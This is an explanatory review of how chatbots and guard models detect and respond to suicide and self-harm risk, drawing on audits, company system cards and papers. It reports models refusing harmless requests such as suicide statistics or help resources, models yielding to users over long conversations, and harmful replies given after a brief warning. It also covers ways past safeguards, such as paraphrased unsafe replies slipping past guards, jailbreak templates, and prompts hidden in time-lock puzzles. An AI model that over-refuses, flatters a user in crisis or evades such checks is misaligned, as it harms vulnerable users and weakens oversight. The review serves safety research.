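| | Anthropic | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Banner with local crisis services, while Claude stays supportive | Pi acknowledges the distress and refers the user to local crisis services |
| Interrupting the conversation | Not mentioned | Pi interrupts conversations that could encourage self-harm, and may pause the chat |
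| Fiction, or worry about someone else | Can also trigger the banner | Not mentioned |
| Concerns that users or others report | Staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is | The company analyses feedback for systemic problems |
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 |
| Thresholds and error rates | Not given | Not given |

Neither protocol includes error rates, so a regulator or parent can learn what each company intends to do, but not how often it succeeds or whether one company misses many more people than the other.

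### How people in distress may take an interruption

No one seems to have published measurements of how people in distress react when a chatbot refuses a request, repeats a helpline number or ends the conversation. The available evidence is mostly clinicians' arguments and tests of what chatbots write.

One argument for staying in the conversation is that many people won't seek help anywhere else. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some people avoid helplines because they fear a call will bring the police or an involuntary stay in hospital, and others don't know helplines exist. If the chatbot gives these people a phone number and ends the conversation, they may have nobody to talk to.

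Clinicians also care about how a referral happens. In a "warm handoff", one professional introduces the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study of adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs were linked to significantly better results than electronic referrals. A helpline banner is more like an electronic referral, but the study took place in a children's clinic and found only a correlation, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. Participants in Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop considered warm handoffs from chatbots a largely unsolved problem.

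Ateev Mehrotra, who co-authored a RAND study of how chatbots respond to questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots have mostly put the problem back on the person by telling them to call a hotline. The RAND researchers accept that such referrals may help but consider it a missed opportunity when a chatbot offers nothing more.

The case for interrupting a conversation is that a chatbot can't do everything a clinician can. A good therapist sympathises with a patient but also challenges hopeless thoughts, whereas chatbots tend to agree with the user. Society also allows clinicians to override a patient's freedom in an emergency, a responsibility that Mehrotra notes chatbots don't have. A long conversation with a chatbot may therefore feel like care without providing the protection a clinician could.

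Common Sense Media, a children's safety nonprofit, worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine on a 2025 assessment that rated the risk of using chatbots for teenagers' mental health support "unacceptable". The nonprofit warned that a chatbot's empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying human help, and that follow-up questions and agreement can keep a teenager chatting even during an acute crisis.

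Tests suggest that many chatbots already withdraw too much by clinical standards. Santos and colleagues (2025) checked six models for five behaviours that mental health professionals recommend, such as acknowledging the risk, giving specific resources and inviting the person to continue. Few of the models consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues (2025) found that the open model OLMo-2 became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of suicide risk. But both studies compared replies with professional advice, so neither established whether users would have been safer if the chatbot had kept talking with them.

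The harm from unnecessary refusals is more obvious. In the RAND study, Gemini refused to answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT refused to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. A person who asks for those resources is already looking for help, and a refusal makes it harder to find.

The effect of repeating a helpline number is less clear. Nepal and colleagues tested scripted users who kept declining help and couldn't feel ignored or change their minds. A real person might take the fifth repetition as a sign that the chatbot isn't listening, or might finally call. If OpenAI's count in the Raine case is right, even 100 recommendations can fail to prevent a death, but we can't tell from one case how often they help.

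Alerting someone else could also discourage people from speaking openly. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospitalisation, and some users might fear a message to their family just as much. Letting users choose a trusted contact in advance reduces this problem, although people with nobody to name would not benefit.

Privacy makes all these effects hard to measure. Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines, and helplines can't see anything about the user's account. A company could count how many people click a banner, but it would need their consent and a partner organisation to find out whether they spoke to someone and felt better afterwards.

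Given how little evidence there is, blocking a harmful reply seems easier to justify than ending the conversation. The app can replace the dangerous text with a supportive message and let the user keep talking, which addresses the main concern on each side. The choice is harder when a user asks for the same instructions again after every block. A short pause like Pi's might be reasonable in that case, if the screen still offers a helpline and a way to reach someone the user trusts.

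## When the same risk is worded differently

Someone who writes that everyone might be better off without them may be in as much danger as someone who writes that they are thinking about suicide. Only the second message contains an obviously alarming word, so a safeguard that handles it well can easily miss the first.

One reason is that developers can collect or generate training examples for only some of the ways people express a risk, and the blunt ones are the easiest to think of. In Verily's simulated test set, for example, nearly all the crisis messages stated the danger outright.

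Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that safeguard models often rely too heavily on keywords that happened to appear with harmful labels in their training data. Their performance drops significantly when the mix of keywords changes.

Suppose, for example, that the word "suicide" appears in 80% of the risky messages in a training set and 2% of the harmless ones. A detector that flags every message containing the word would look fairly good on that data, missing 20% of the risky messages and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. In an app whose users mostly hint at suicide, only 20% of risky messages might contain the word, so the same detector would miss 80% of them. In a bereavement group, 40% of harmless messages might contain the word, and the detector would wrongly flag all of those.

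People in distress also have reasons to hint at their risk rather than state it, such as fear of forced hospitalisation, so an indirect remark may be the only signal a detector gets.

### How far verdicts change when the meaning doesn't

Researchers can measure this weakness by rewording a text and checking whether the verdict changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) did this with six open guard models that score a chatbot's reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Both sentences decline a request, but the guard may have reacted to the word "unsafe" in the second.

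For the main test, a language model wrote several paraphrases of each reply. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase reversed the original verdict, for the larger guard in each family:

| Guard model | Original clearly unsafe | Original in between | Original clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
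| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

Clearly safe replies almost never changed category when reworded, but clearly unsafe ones often did. The second error is more dangerous because a harmful reply could reach the user just by being phrased differently.

Some of the reversals may be legitimate, because the model that checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning was imperfect. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning, although this rose above 90% when the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts. The replies also came from a dataset about hateful language. The closest result for self-harm is from the IBM detector, which caught many fewer posts once a model had paraphrased them.

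A guard can change its verdict even when the text it judges stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guards on more than 6,000 harmful requests and on eight language models' replies to them, with and without retrieved documents in the guard's input. Chatbots often look up such documents to help them answer. Adding them reversed some verdicts. The number of documents made little difference, but documents relevant to the request caused more reversals. Articles about depression would be relevant in this way if a chatbot looked them up before answering a distressed user. General-purpose remedies helped only marginally.

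Chatbots themselves are inconsistent too. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, wrote groups of prompts with the same intent but different forms. Some used strict formats such as multiple choice, and others put the request inside a common jailbreak template. In one of their tests, GPT-5.2 responded correctly to 85% of the safety prompts but got every prompt right in only 26% of the groups.

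The lower figure looks worse than it is, because one mistake fails a whole group. If a group had eight prompts and errors were independent, a model that got 85% of prompts right would pass only about a quarter of the groups:

$$0.85^8 \approx 0.27$$

Still, each user sends only one version, and their safety shouldn't depend on which one they happen to choose.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. Models that looked safe on individual prompts often did not stay safe across all the versions, and rewording a dual-use request could change their behaviour. High-level answers on risky topics were not reliably safe either, which is a problem for safe-completion training because it teaches models to give such answers when a subject is restricted.

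### How five models answered indirect messages

The most detailed evidence on mental health messages comes from *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), an audit in *JMIR Mental Health*. It sampled 2,046 messages from 12 public collections and sent each one three times to five models. GPT-4o mini labelled about 60% of the messages as no crisis, 19% as suicidal thoughts and 7% as self-harm, and put the rest in four smaller categories. It then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol that psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience helped write.

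| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.5% |

The overall rates are low partly because most of the messages showed no crisis. The self-harm rates are based on 139 messages, with 417 replies per model, so Grok's 17.5% is 73 replies and DeepSeek's 1.9% is eight.

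All five models did worse when the user hinted at a risk, wrote ambiguously, or asked for information without saying why. They were more likely to reply with neutral facts or even instructions, and made little attempt to find out whether the person was in danger. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern in the replies they read, but give no separate failure rate for indirect messages.

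The researchers add that models could fail in this way even when they can label the message as a sign of crisis. Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply may partly explain this. This finding also supports passing a classifier's alarm on to the chatbot, as Farinhas and colleagues did.

Harmful replies from Grok and Llama typically opened with a brief warning and then gave detailed instructions. A streaming guard that classified such a reply by its first sentence would let it through, and a person in crisis might take the warning as a sign that the rest was safe.

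GPT-4o mini labelled the messages, judged the replies and was one of the five models tested, which could have biased the results. However, it gave its own replies the lowest average score, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while two experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labelled it as no crisis about half the time.

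The models received each message without any earlier conversation or system prompt, so the audit did not cover the safeguards that companies add to their apps. All the messages were in English, so the results may not hold for people who express distress in another language. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Four test sets and 20,000 real conversations

Researchers usually choose or write the messages in a safety test, and these may differ a lot from what people actually type. *Beyond Simulations* compares test messages with real ones. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the study found that Ash did well. The team first ran four published test sets on Ash's model and on three versions of GPT-5, repeating each item 100 times. The table gives the results for suicide and self-harm, plus eating disorders for the set of plainly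 unsafe requests.

| Test | What it counts | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| 10 risky requests | Harmful replies | 0.4% | 12.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| The same 10, after a follow-up that gives a harmless purpose | Harmful replies | 10.0% | 13.0% | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Plainly unsafe requests | Unsafe replies | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
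| Multi-turn jailbreak about suicide | Unsafe replies | 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.1 looks almost perfectly safe on some tests and harmful about half the time on others. A developer who ran only the plainly unsafe requests would have missed the problem. The follow-up changed only the stated purpose. Ash's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10%, while GPT-5.2's rate fell.

A low score in the first row isn't necessarily better, because a direct answer is often the right one. Some of the 30 questions are about public statistics, and clinicians rated these as very low risk. The GPT models answered them every time, while Ash answered them only about 5% of the time, so Ash's low score partly reflects a reluctance to answer harmless questions. On the six questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, GPT-5 and Ash were about equally safe.

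The researchers then sampled real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but Ash's own classifier had not. The researchers required one flag out of four for a review in September and three in December.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
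|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

Ash's classifier missed 80 conversations that involved a real risk. If all 456 conversations it flagged involved a real risk, it missed about 15% of the risky conversations. If some were false alarms, it missed a larger share. In 77 of the 80, Ash's conversational model offered crisis resources anyway. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for their thoughts of self-harm and suicide. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

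The three remaining cases involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign was a two-letter abbreviation in the user's last message. The other two users received crisis resources in a later conversation.

Three failures in 800 flagged conversations is a rate of 0.38%, far below most of the harmful-reply rates on the ten risky requests. The two parts of the study measured different things, so this gap doesn't show that the tests exaggerate the danger. The tests ran Ash's model without the classifier that also protected real users. Most of the tests counted harmful or unsafe replies, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. A reply that gave a helpline number and then said something harmful would have passed the audit.

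The psychologists also saw none of the 19,200 conversations that the language model didn't flag. If one in a thousand of those contained a hint that every detector missed, there would be about 19 more failures, so the researchers call their figure a lower bound. They didn't measure false alarms.

A test set of ten requests repeated 100 times can show that a model sometimes gives a harmful answer, but developers need to audit real conversations to learn how often people make such requests and how they word them.

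### Training a safeguard to ignore the wording

Some of these failures occur because a safeguard treats two wordings of the same meaning differently, and better training can reduce them. Others occur because people with different purposes use the same words, so a safeguard can't determine a speaker's purpose from the words alone.

For the first problem, developers can add paraphrases to the training data, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. They can also penalise inconsistency directly. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards with a consistency loss, which needs no human labels:

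$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the safety scores for $n$ paraphrases of one reply, and $\hat{p}$ is a shared target. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. The high score pulls their mean up to 0.33. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean as the target, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe and became less accurate. Their method instead checks which way the scores are skewed. In this example it would set the target at about 0.15, close to the main group of low scores.

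| Guard model | Average reversal rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |

A guard can become more consistent and still be inaccurate. ShieldGemma's reversal rate fell by almost half, yet it still judged fewer than half the replies in the accuracy test correctly. The benefits carried over unevenly to styles the guards hadn't practised on, such as legal jargon. All six guards reversed clearly unsafe verdicts less often, but three reversed clearly safe ones more often.

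The method could also make a guard worse if most of the guard's scores are wrong. Suppose a reply subtly encourages suicide, and the guard detects the danger in only one of five paraphrases. The method would treat that one low score as an outlier, set a high target, and train the guard to score that paraphrase as safe too. For indirect language about self-harm, where guards are weakest, developers would probably also need some labels from clinicians.

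Wang and colleagues get around this by using prompts with answers that software can check, such as multiple-choice questions. They call these prompts anchors. An older approach penalises any difference between the model's failure rates on different versions of a prompt. If the model fails on 10% of anchors and 50% of open-ended versions, training can eliminate that penalty by moving both rates to 30%, which makes the anchors worse. Wang and colleagues instead hold the anchor's rate fixed in the penalty:

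$$\Omega = (R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{anchor}})^2$$

The penalty can then fall only if the open-ended rate moves towards 10%. They tested this on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, using safety prompts that they had built differently from the training prompts:

| Model | Single prompts correct | Groups with every prompt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 13.7% |
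| With the older penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| With the anchored penalty | 88.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.1% | 26.5% |

The comparison with GPT-5.2 favours the smaller model, which was trained on similar groups of prompts. The prompts were also based on a collection of harmful requests, so a model that refused too often could still score well.

In another test, Wang and colleagues rewarded open-ended replies just for containing stock refusal phrases. A model given ordinary training scored nearly full marks on this measure but did poorly with a stricter judge. A model trained with the anchored penalty did well on both. This matters for self-harm, where a stock apology may pass an automatic check without helping the user.

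### When the words are the same but the purpose differs

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that a request can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why, and that safety systems usually lack this information. A worried parent, a novelist and a person in crisis can all send the same question, and paraphrasing it does not show who is asking or why.

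A little arithmetic shows how strict the limit is. Suppose a safeguard sees only the text and answers a particular question with probability $a$. It must treat everyone who sends that text alike, so it answers a share $a$ of the people at risk and refuses a share $1-a$ of everyone else. For that question,

$$\text{false negative rate} + \text{false positive rate} = a + (1 - a) = 1$$

If a safeguard answers 90% of the time, it fails 90% of the people at risk. Lowering that rate to 10% means it turns away 90% of the others. A better classifier can't reduce the sum of these two error rates, because the text contains no more information that would help it tell the two groups apart.

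Reading the model's activations doesn't add the missing facts either. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look the same on the surface. Schwarz describes probes as able to detect risk but not to judge context.

Extra context helps only if it is trustworthy. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* considers attackers who can imitate a harmless user's request and conversation history. It derives the minimum help such attackers will get under any safeguard that still allows useful answers. A model therefore can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access. Both this paper and Wybitul's suggest verifying users, so that a chemist with credentials could get answers that an anonymous user couldn't.

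Credentials are much less useful for judging the risk of self-harm. A nurse's licence is good evidence of a professional reason to ask about overdoses, but it doesn't show whether the nurse is suicidal tonight. Most people in crisis aren't trying to imitate a harmless user, though, so the rest of the conversation may reveal the risk. A chatbot may also learn more by gently asking why the person wants to know than by any further analysis of the original message.

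The arithmetic also includes only two choices, answering or refusing. A chatbot can often give a reply that is safe for everyone who might have sent the message. Uppaal and colleagues found that replies which turned an ambiguous request into a safer task were substantially less likely to cross the safety boundary. If a user asks about the dangers of a medicine, for example, the chatbot could explain safe storage and where to find urgent help, and ask how the user is doing. That reply would be useful to the parent without giving instructions to the person in crisis.

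### What an outside filter can't guarantee

Even when a text contains evidence of harm, a filter may lack the computing power to find it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* for filters without access to the model's parameters.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One design asks for the result of squaring a number $t$ times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$:

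$$s = x^{2^t} \bmod N$$

Someone who knows the two prime factors of $N$ can take a shortcut, but as far as mathematicians know, everyone else must do the $t$ squarings one after another. A model with time to solve such a puzzle can read a harmful request locked inside it, but a faster filter can't detect the request.

The theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that a filter $F$ can't tell from the innocent ones:

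$$\Pr[F \text{ flags a harmful prompt}] \approx \Pr[F \text{ flags an innocent prompt}]$$

If the filter flags 0.1% of innocent prompts, it will catch only about 0.1% of the harmful ones. This holds if time-lock puzzles exist and the filter runs significantly faster than the model. A second theorem covers filters on replies, even filters that run longer than the model. It assumes the harm lies in long-term consequences that neither the model nor the filter can compute directly.

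These results rule out a guarantee that works for every possible model, but they don't predict how often a filter will fail in practice. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), accepts that the model it constructs may behave in a contrived way, but argues that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. It concludes that auditors need access to a model's internals.

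Anthropic's cascade doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions because its first stage reads the model's activations. A person in despair also usually gives hints that another person could understand, rather than hiding a message inside a mathematical puzzle. For self-harm, better examples and more context are therefore likely to matter more than the theorem's limits.

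## When risk builds up over a conversation

A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours or return to it every night for months. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

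The model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so the training itself stays intact. What changes is the text that the model processes. That leaves several possible causes:

- **Fading:** The user's early warning is now one message among hundreds, and the model gives it too little weight.
- **Consistency:** The model tends to continue in the manner of its own earlier replies, including bad ones.
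- **Accommodation:** The model gradually gives way to a user who keeps disagreeing or pleading.
- **Missing history:** A classifier that receives only the latest message, or a chatbot in a new conversation, has no access to what the user said before.

### Anthropic's three tests

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, and several other models in three ways, always without the system prompt.

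The single-turn test gives Claude one artificial message about suicide or self-harm, with no earlier conversation. The multi-turn test uses longer scenarios and checks, for instance, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

The recovery test starts from real conversations that users shared through Claude's feedback button, in which they described mental health struggles, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly. The newer model receives a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling, and has to continue it.

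| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Recovery in real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ by 1.4 percentage points on single messages and by 55 points in the recovery test, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed most of the improvement.

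Opus 4.5 did better on the recovery test than on the multi-turn scenarios, although Anthropic describes the recovery test as harder. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two tests use different conversations, and only some of the real conversations contained bad replies. The 91% figure also isn't an estimate of how often Claude handles a conversation well from the start.

The lower multi-turn scores don't prove that a model gets worse as it goes along, because a longer conversation also gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a conversation passes only if all ten of the model's replies are appropriate, and each reply has the same 98.6% chance:

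$$0.986^{10} \approx 0.87$$

That is almost exactly Opus 4.5's multi-turn score, and the calculation assumes no deterioration over the conversation. The same calculation gives 75% for Opus 4.1, well above the 56% it scored, so a constant error rate explains less of that model's failures. This is a rough guide, because Anthropic doesn't give the length of the scenarios and they test skills that a single reply can't show.

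Measuring deterioration properly requires comparing replies at different points in a conversation. OpenAI came closer to this in October 2025 with a set of long conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. It based them on real situations and chose ones that were likely to go wrong. The newest version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, and its safety held up better as conversations went on, which implies that the older model's safety weakened with length.

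OpenAI estimated that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in these conversations, but didn't say whether that meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being safe, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be safe throughout.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a stricter multi-turn test. Policy experts specify a simulated user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The card dates from September, and Anthropic announced the model's next version two months later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

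These are the results for suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, with Claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The margins of error are wide. If they are 95% confidence intervals, those for Fable 5.1 imply a test of only about 50 conversations, so the differences between models could easily be chance. The effect of the system prompt is much too large to be chance. Adding Claude.ai's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 40% to 6%.

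A company that builds a companion app on Claude writes its own system prompt, so its users may get a result closer to the weaker one. Anthropic encourages these developers to add comparable safeguards. None of the figures reflect the additional protections Anthropic runs in production, such as probes.

Fable 5.1's 60% isn't directly comparable with the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored a year earlier, because Anthropic has changed the test since then. Grading alone can change such scores considerably. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% in multi-turn self-harm conversations, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6, and attributes the rise to updated graders. However, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had actually got worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely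 fixed the problem by updating Claude.ai's system prompt.

Anthropic's experts also read the Fable 5.1 conversations. In self-harm conversations, the model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 had. But it sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and it sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help. Both kinds of remark always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support, but Anthropic still considers them undesirable and added instructions against the first kind to the system prompt.

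In other subject areas, reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says the model could be better at sustaining a safety judgement over a long conversation. The card reports no recovery test for self-harm, so readers can't tell from it whether the newer models correct course as reliably as Opus 4.5 did.

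OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically, no single message in these conversations reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI tested the model alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains on every test set.

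Outside testing suggests that more than one company's models have this problem. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the Seattle firm Mpathic tested how six leading models handle conversations about suicide, using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each that 50 licensed clinicians designed. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

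### Which causes have evidence

Missing history is the strongest explanation, because a detector that receives only one message can't take the previous fifty into account, however good its training. The image that allegedly scored 0% in the Raine case may be an example of this.

Anthropic's recovery test supports the consistency explanation. Anthropic says the model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, which makes changing direction harder. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect within a single reply. But the recovery test has no control group, so Opus 4.1 may have scored 36% partly because the users' situations were difficult. To isolate the effect of the earlier replies, researchers would have to replace the bad ones with good ones and run the same conversations again. Consistency could also help users, since a model that has been careful for fifty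 messages may be more likely to remain so.

The evidence on accommodation comes mostly from research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic ran a second prefilling test on older conversations that might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These rates may be so far below the 91% for self-harm partly because Anthropic didn't select these conversations for bad replies, so many may have needed no correction.

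Haiku's higher score has a drawback, because Anthropic had trained it to push back more and found that users could experience this as excessive. Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5 and sees a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy. Both matter in a conversation about self-harm, where Fable 5.1's remarks about relief are a mild example of accommodating the user.

Fading has the least direct support. Google's probes lost short signals in very long inputs, but those were detectors, not chatbots writing replies. Fable 5.1's results count against a strong version of the idea, because the system prompt greatly reduced failures across whole conversations despite coming before everything else. Text at the beginning can evidently keep its influence, at least in conversations as long as Anthropic's. A user's passing remark might still fade faster than instructions the model has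 learned to follow.

These causes need different remedies. Better training can help a model use an earlier message or abandon a bad line of replies, but it can't help if the model never receives the message.

### How an earlier message changes a later request

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that they have said goodbye to their family and that nobody will need to worry about them after the weekend. On Thursday, the user opens a new conversation and asks how to transfer their dog's registration to their sister. Most people who ask this probably have an ordinary reason, such as moving house or developing an allergy.

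Suppose two million people ask this question and 1,000 of them are at risk of suicide. Earlier in the week, 40% of those at risk sent a message like Monday's, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. These numbers are invented.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks the question | 1,000 | 1,999,000 | 0.05% |
| Those who also sent a message like Monday's | 400 | about 4,000 | about 9% |

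The earlier message makes the risk about 180 times higher, but a chatbot with no record of that message has no basis for doing anything other than explaining the paperwork.

Even with the message, only about 9% of these users are at risk, so refusing to answer would make little sense. The chatbot could explain the transfer, mention what the user said on Monday and ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide. If the user had asked for something that could itself enable harm, the same 9% risk would justify withholding it.

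### OpenAI's safety summaries

If both messages are in one conversation, the model already has the information and only has to use it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training for this case and a separate mechanism for risks that emerge across conversations.

The device is a safety summary, a short, factual note about earlier context that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it. In the invented example, the note might record that the user had said goodbye to relatives and implied not being around after the weekend. ChatGPT uses a note only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI distinguishes the notes from the general memory that personalises replies. For now, the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

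OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should consider it. When a note applies, ChatGPT might try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

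OpenAI doesn't report what share of the responses was safe before or after the change. A 50% improvement could therefore mean very different things, even on the assumption that it refers to a relative increase in safe responses:

| Safe before | Safe after | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Reduction in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 33% |
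| 60% | 90% | 40% | 10% | 75% |

The updated model still fails most of the time in the first row and in one case out of ten in the last. Someone deciding whether to trust the system needs to know which row is closer to its actual failure rate.

The reported gains limit how well the old system can have performed. Safe responses can't exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 50% means at most two-thirds were safe beforehand. If OpenAI meant percentage points, at most half were safe. Either way, at least a third of the earlier version's responses in the long-conversation test were unsafe. In the test across conversations, a 39% relative gain means at least 28% had been unsafe. OpenAI designed both tests around challenging cases, so these failure rates don't apply to everyday use.

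OpenAI's October 2025 figure of over 95% must have come from an easier or different kind of test, because a score that high leaves no room for a 50% improvement. Users in the October conversations asked for harmful instructions, while the risk in the May conversations became clear only over time. A model that reliably refuses explicit requests may still miss risk that builds up gradually.

OpenAI also had more than 4,000 evaluations of the notes, which scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that every note scored 4 or 5, or that about five in six scored 5 and the rest scored 1, the lowest possible score. The second case would be much worse for the people whose notes were wrong.

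### Remembering distress or forgetting it

A false note could affect a user's later conversations, even ones that have nothing to do with suicide. The note might record a friend's crisis, or that of a character in the user's novel, as the user's own. In the example above, about 4,000 people who weren't at risk would have had a warning on file, ten times as many as those who were.

Even an accurate summary can remain in use after the crisis it describes has ended. Someone who has recovered may not want a chatbot to treat an ordinary question with caution because of what they wrote during the crisis. In OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But few everyday chats involve a user with a history of distress, so the average result could hide annoyance among the people most affected.

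The notes may also discourage people from speaking openly, as the fear of forced hospitalisation already does. If enough people stopped confiding in the chatbot, the notes would reduce the information available to protect them.

If the chatbot forgets, on the other hand, a warning disappears whenever the user starts a new chat, which people do mostly for reasons unrelated to hiding anything. A person who has already described their despair would have to do so again to get a careful reply. If they didn't, the chatbot might help with a request it would have refused an hour earlier. That mistake could lead to a death, while an unnecessary note may lead only to an unneeded question about how someone is feeling.

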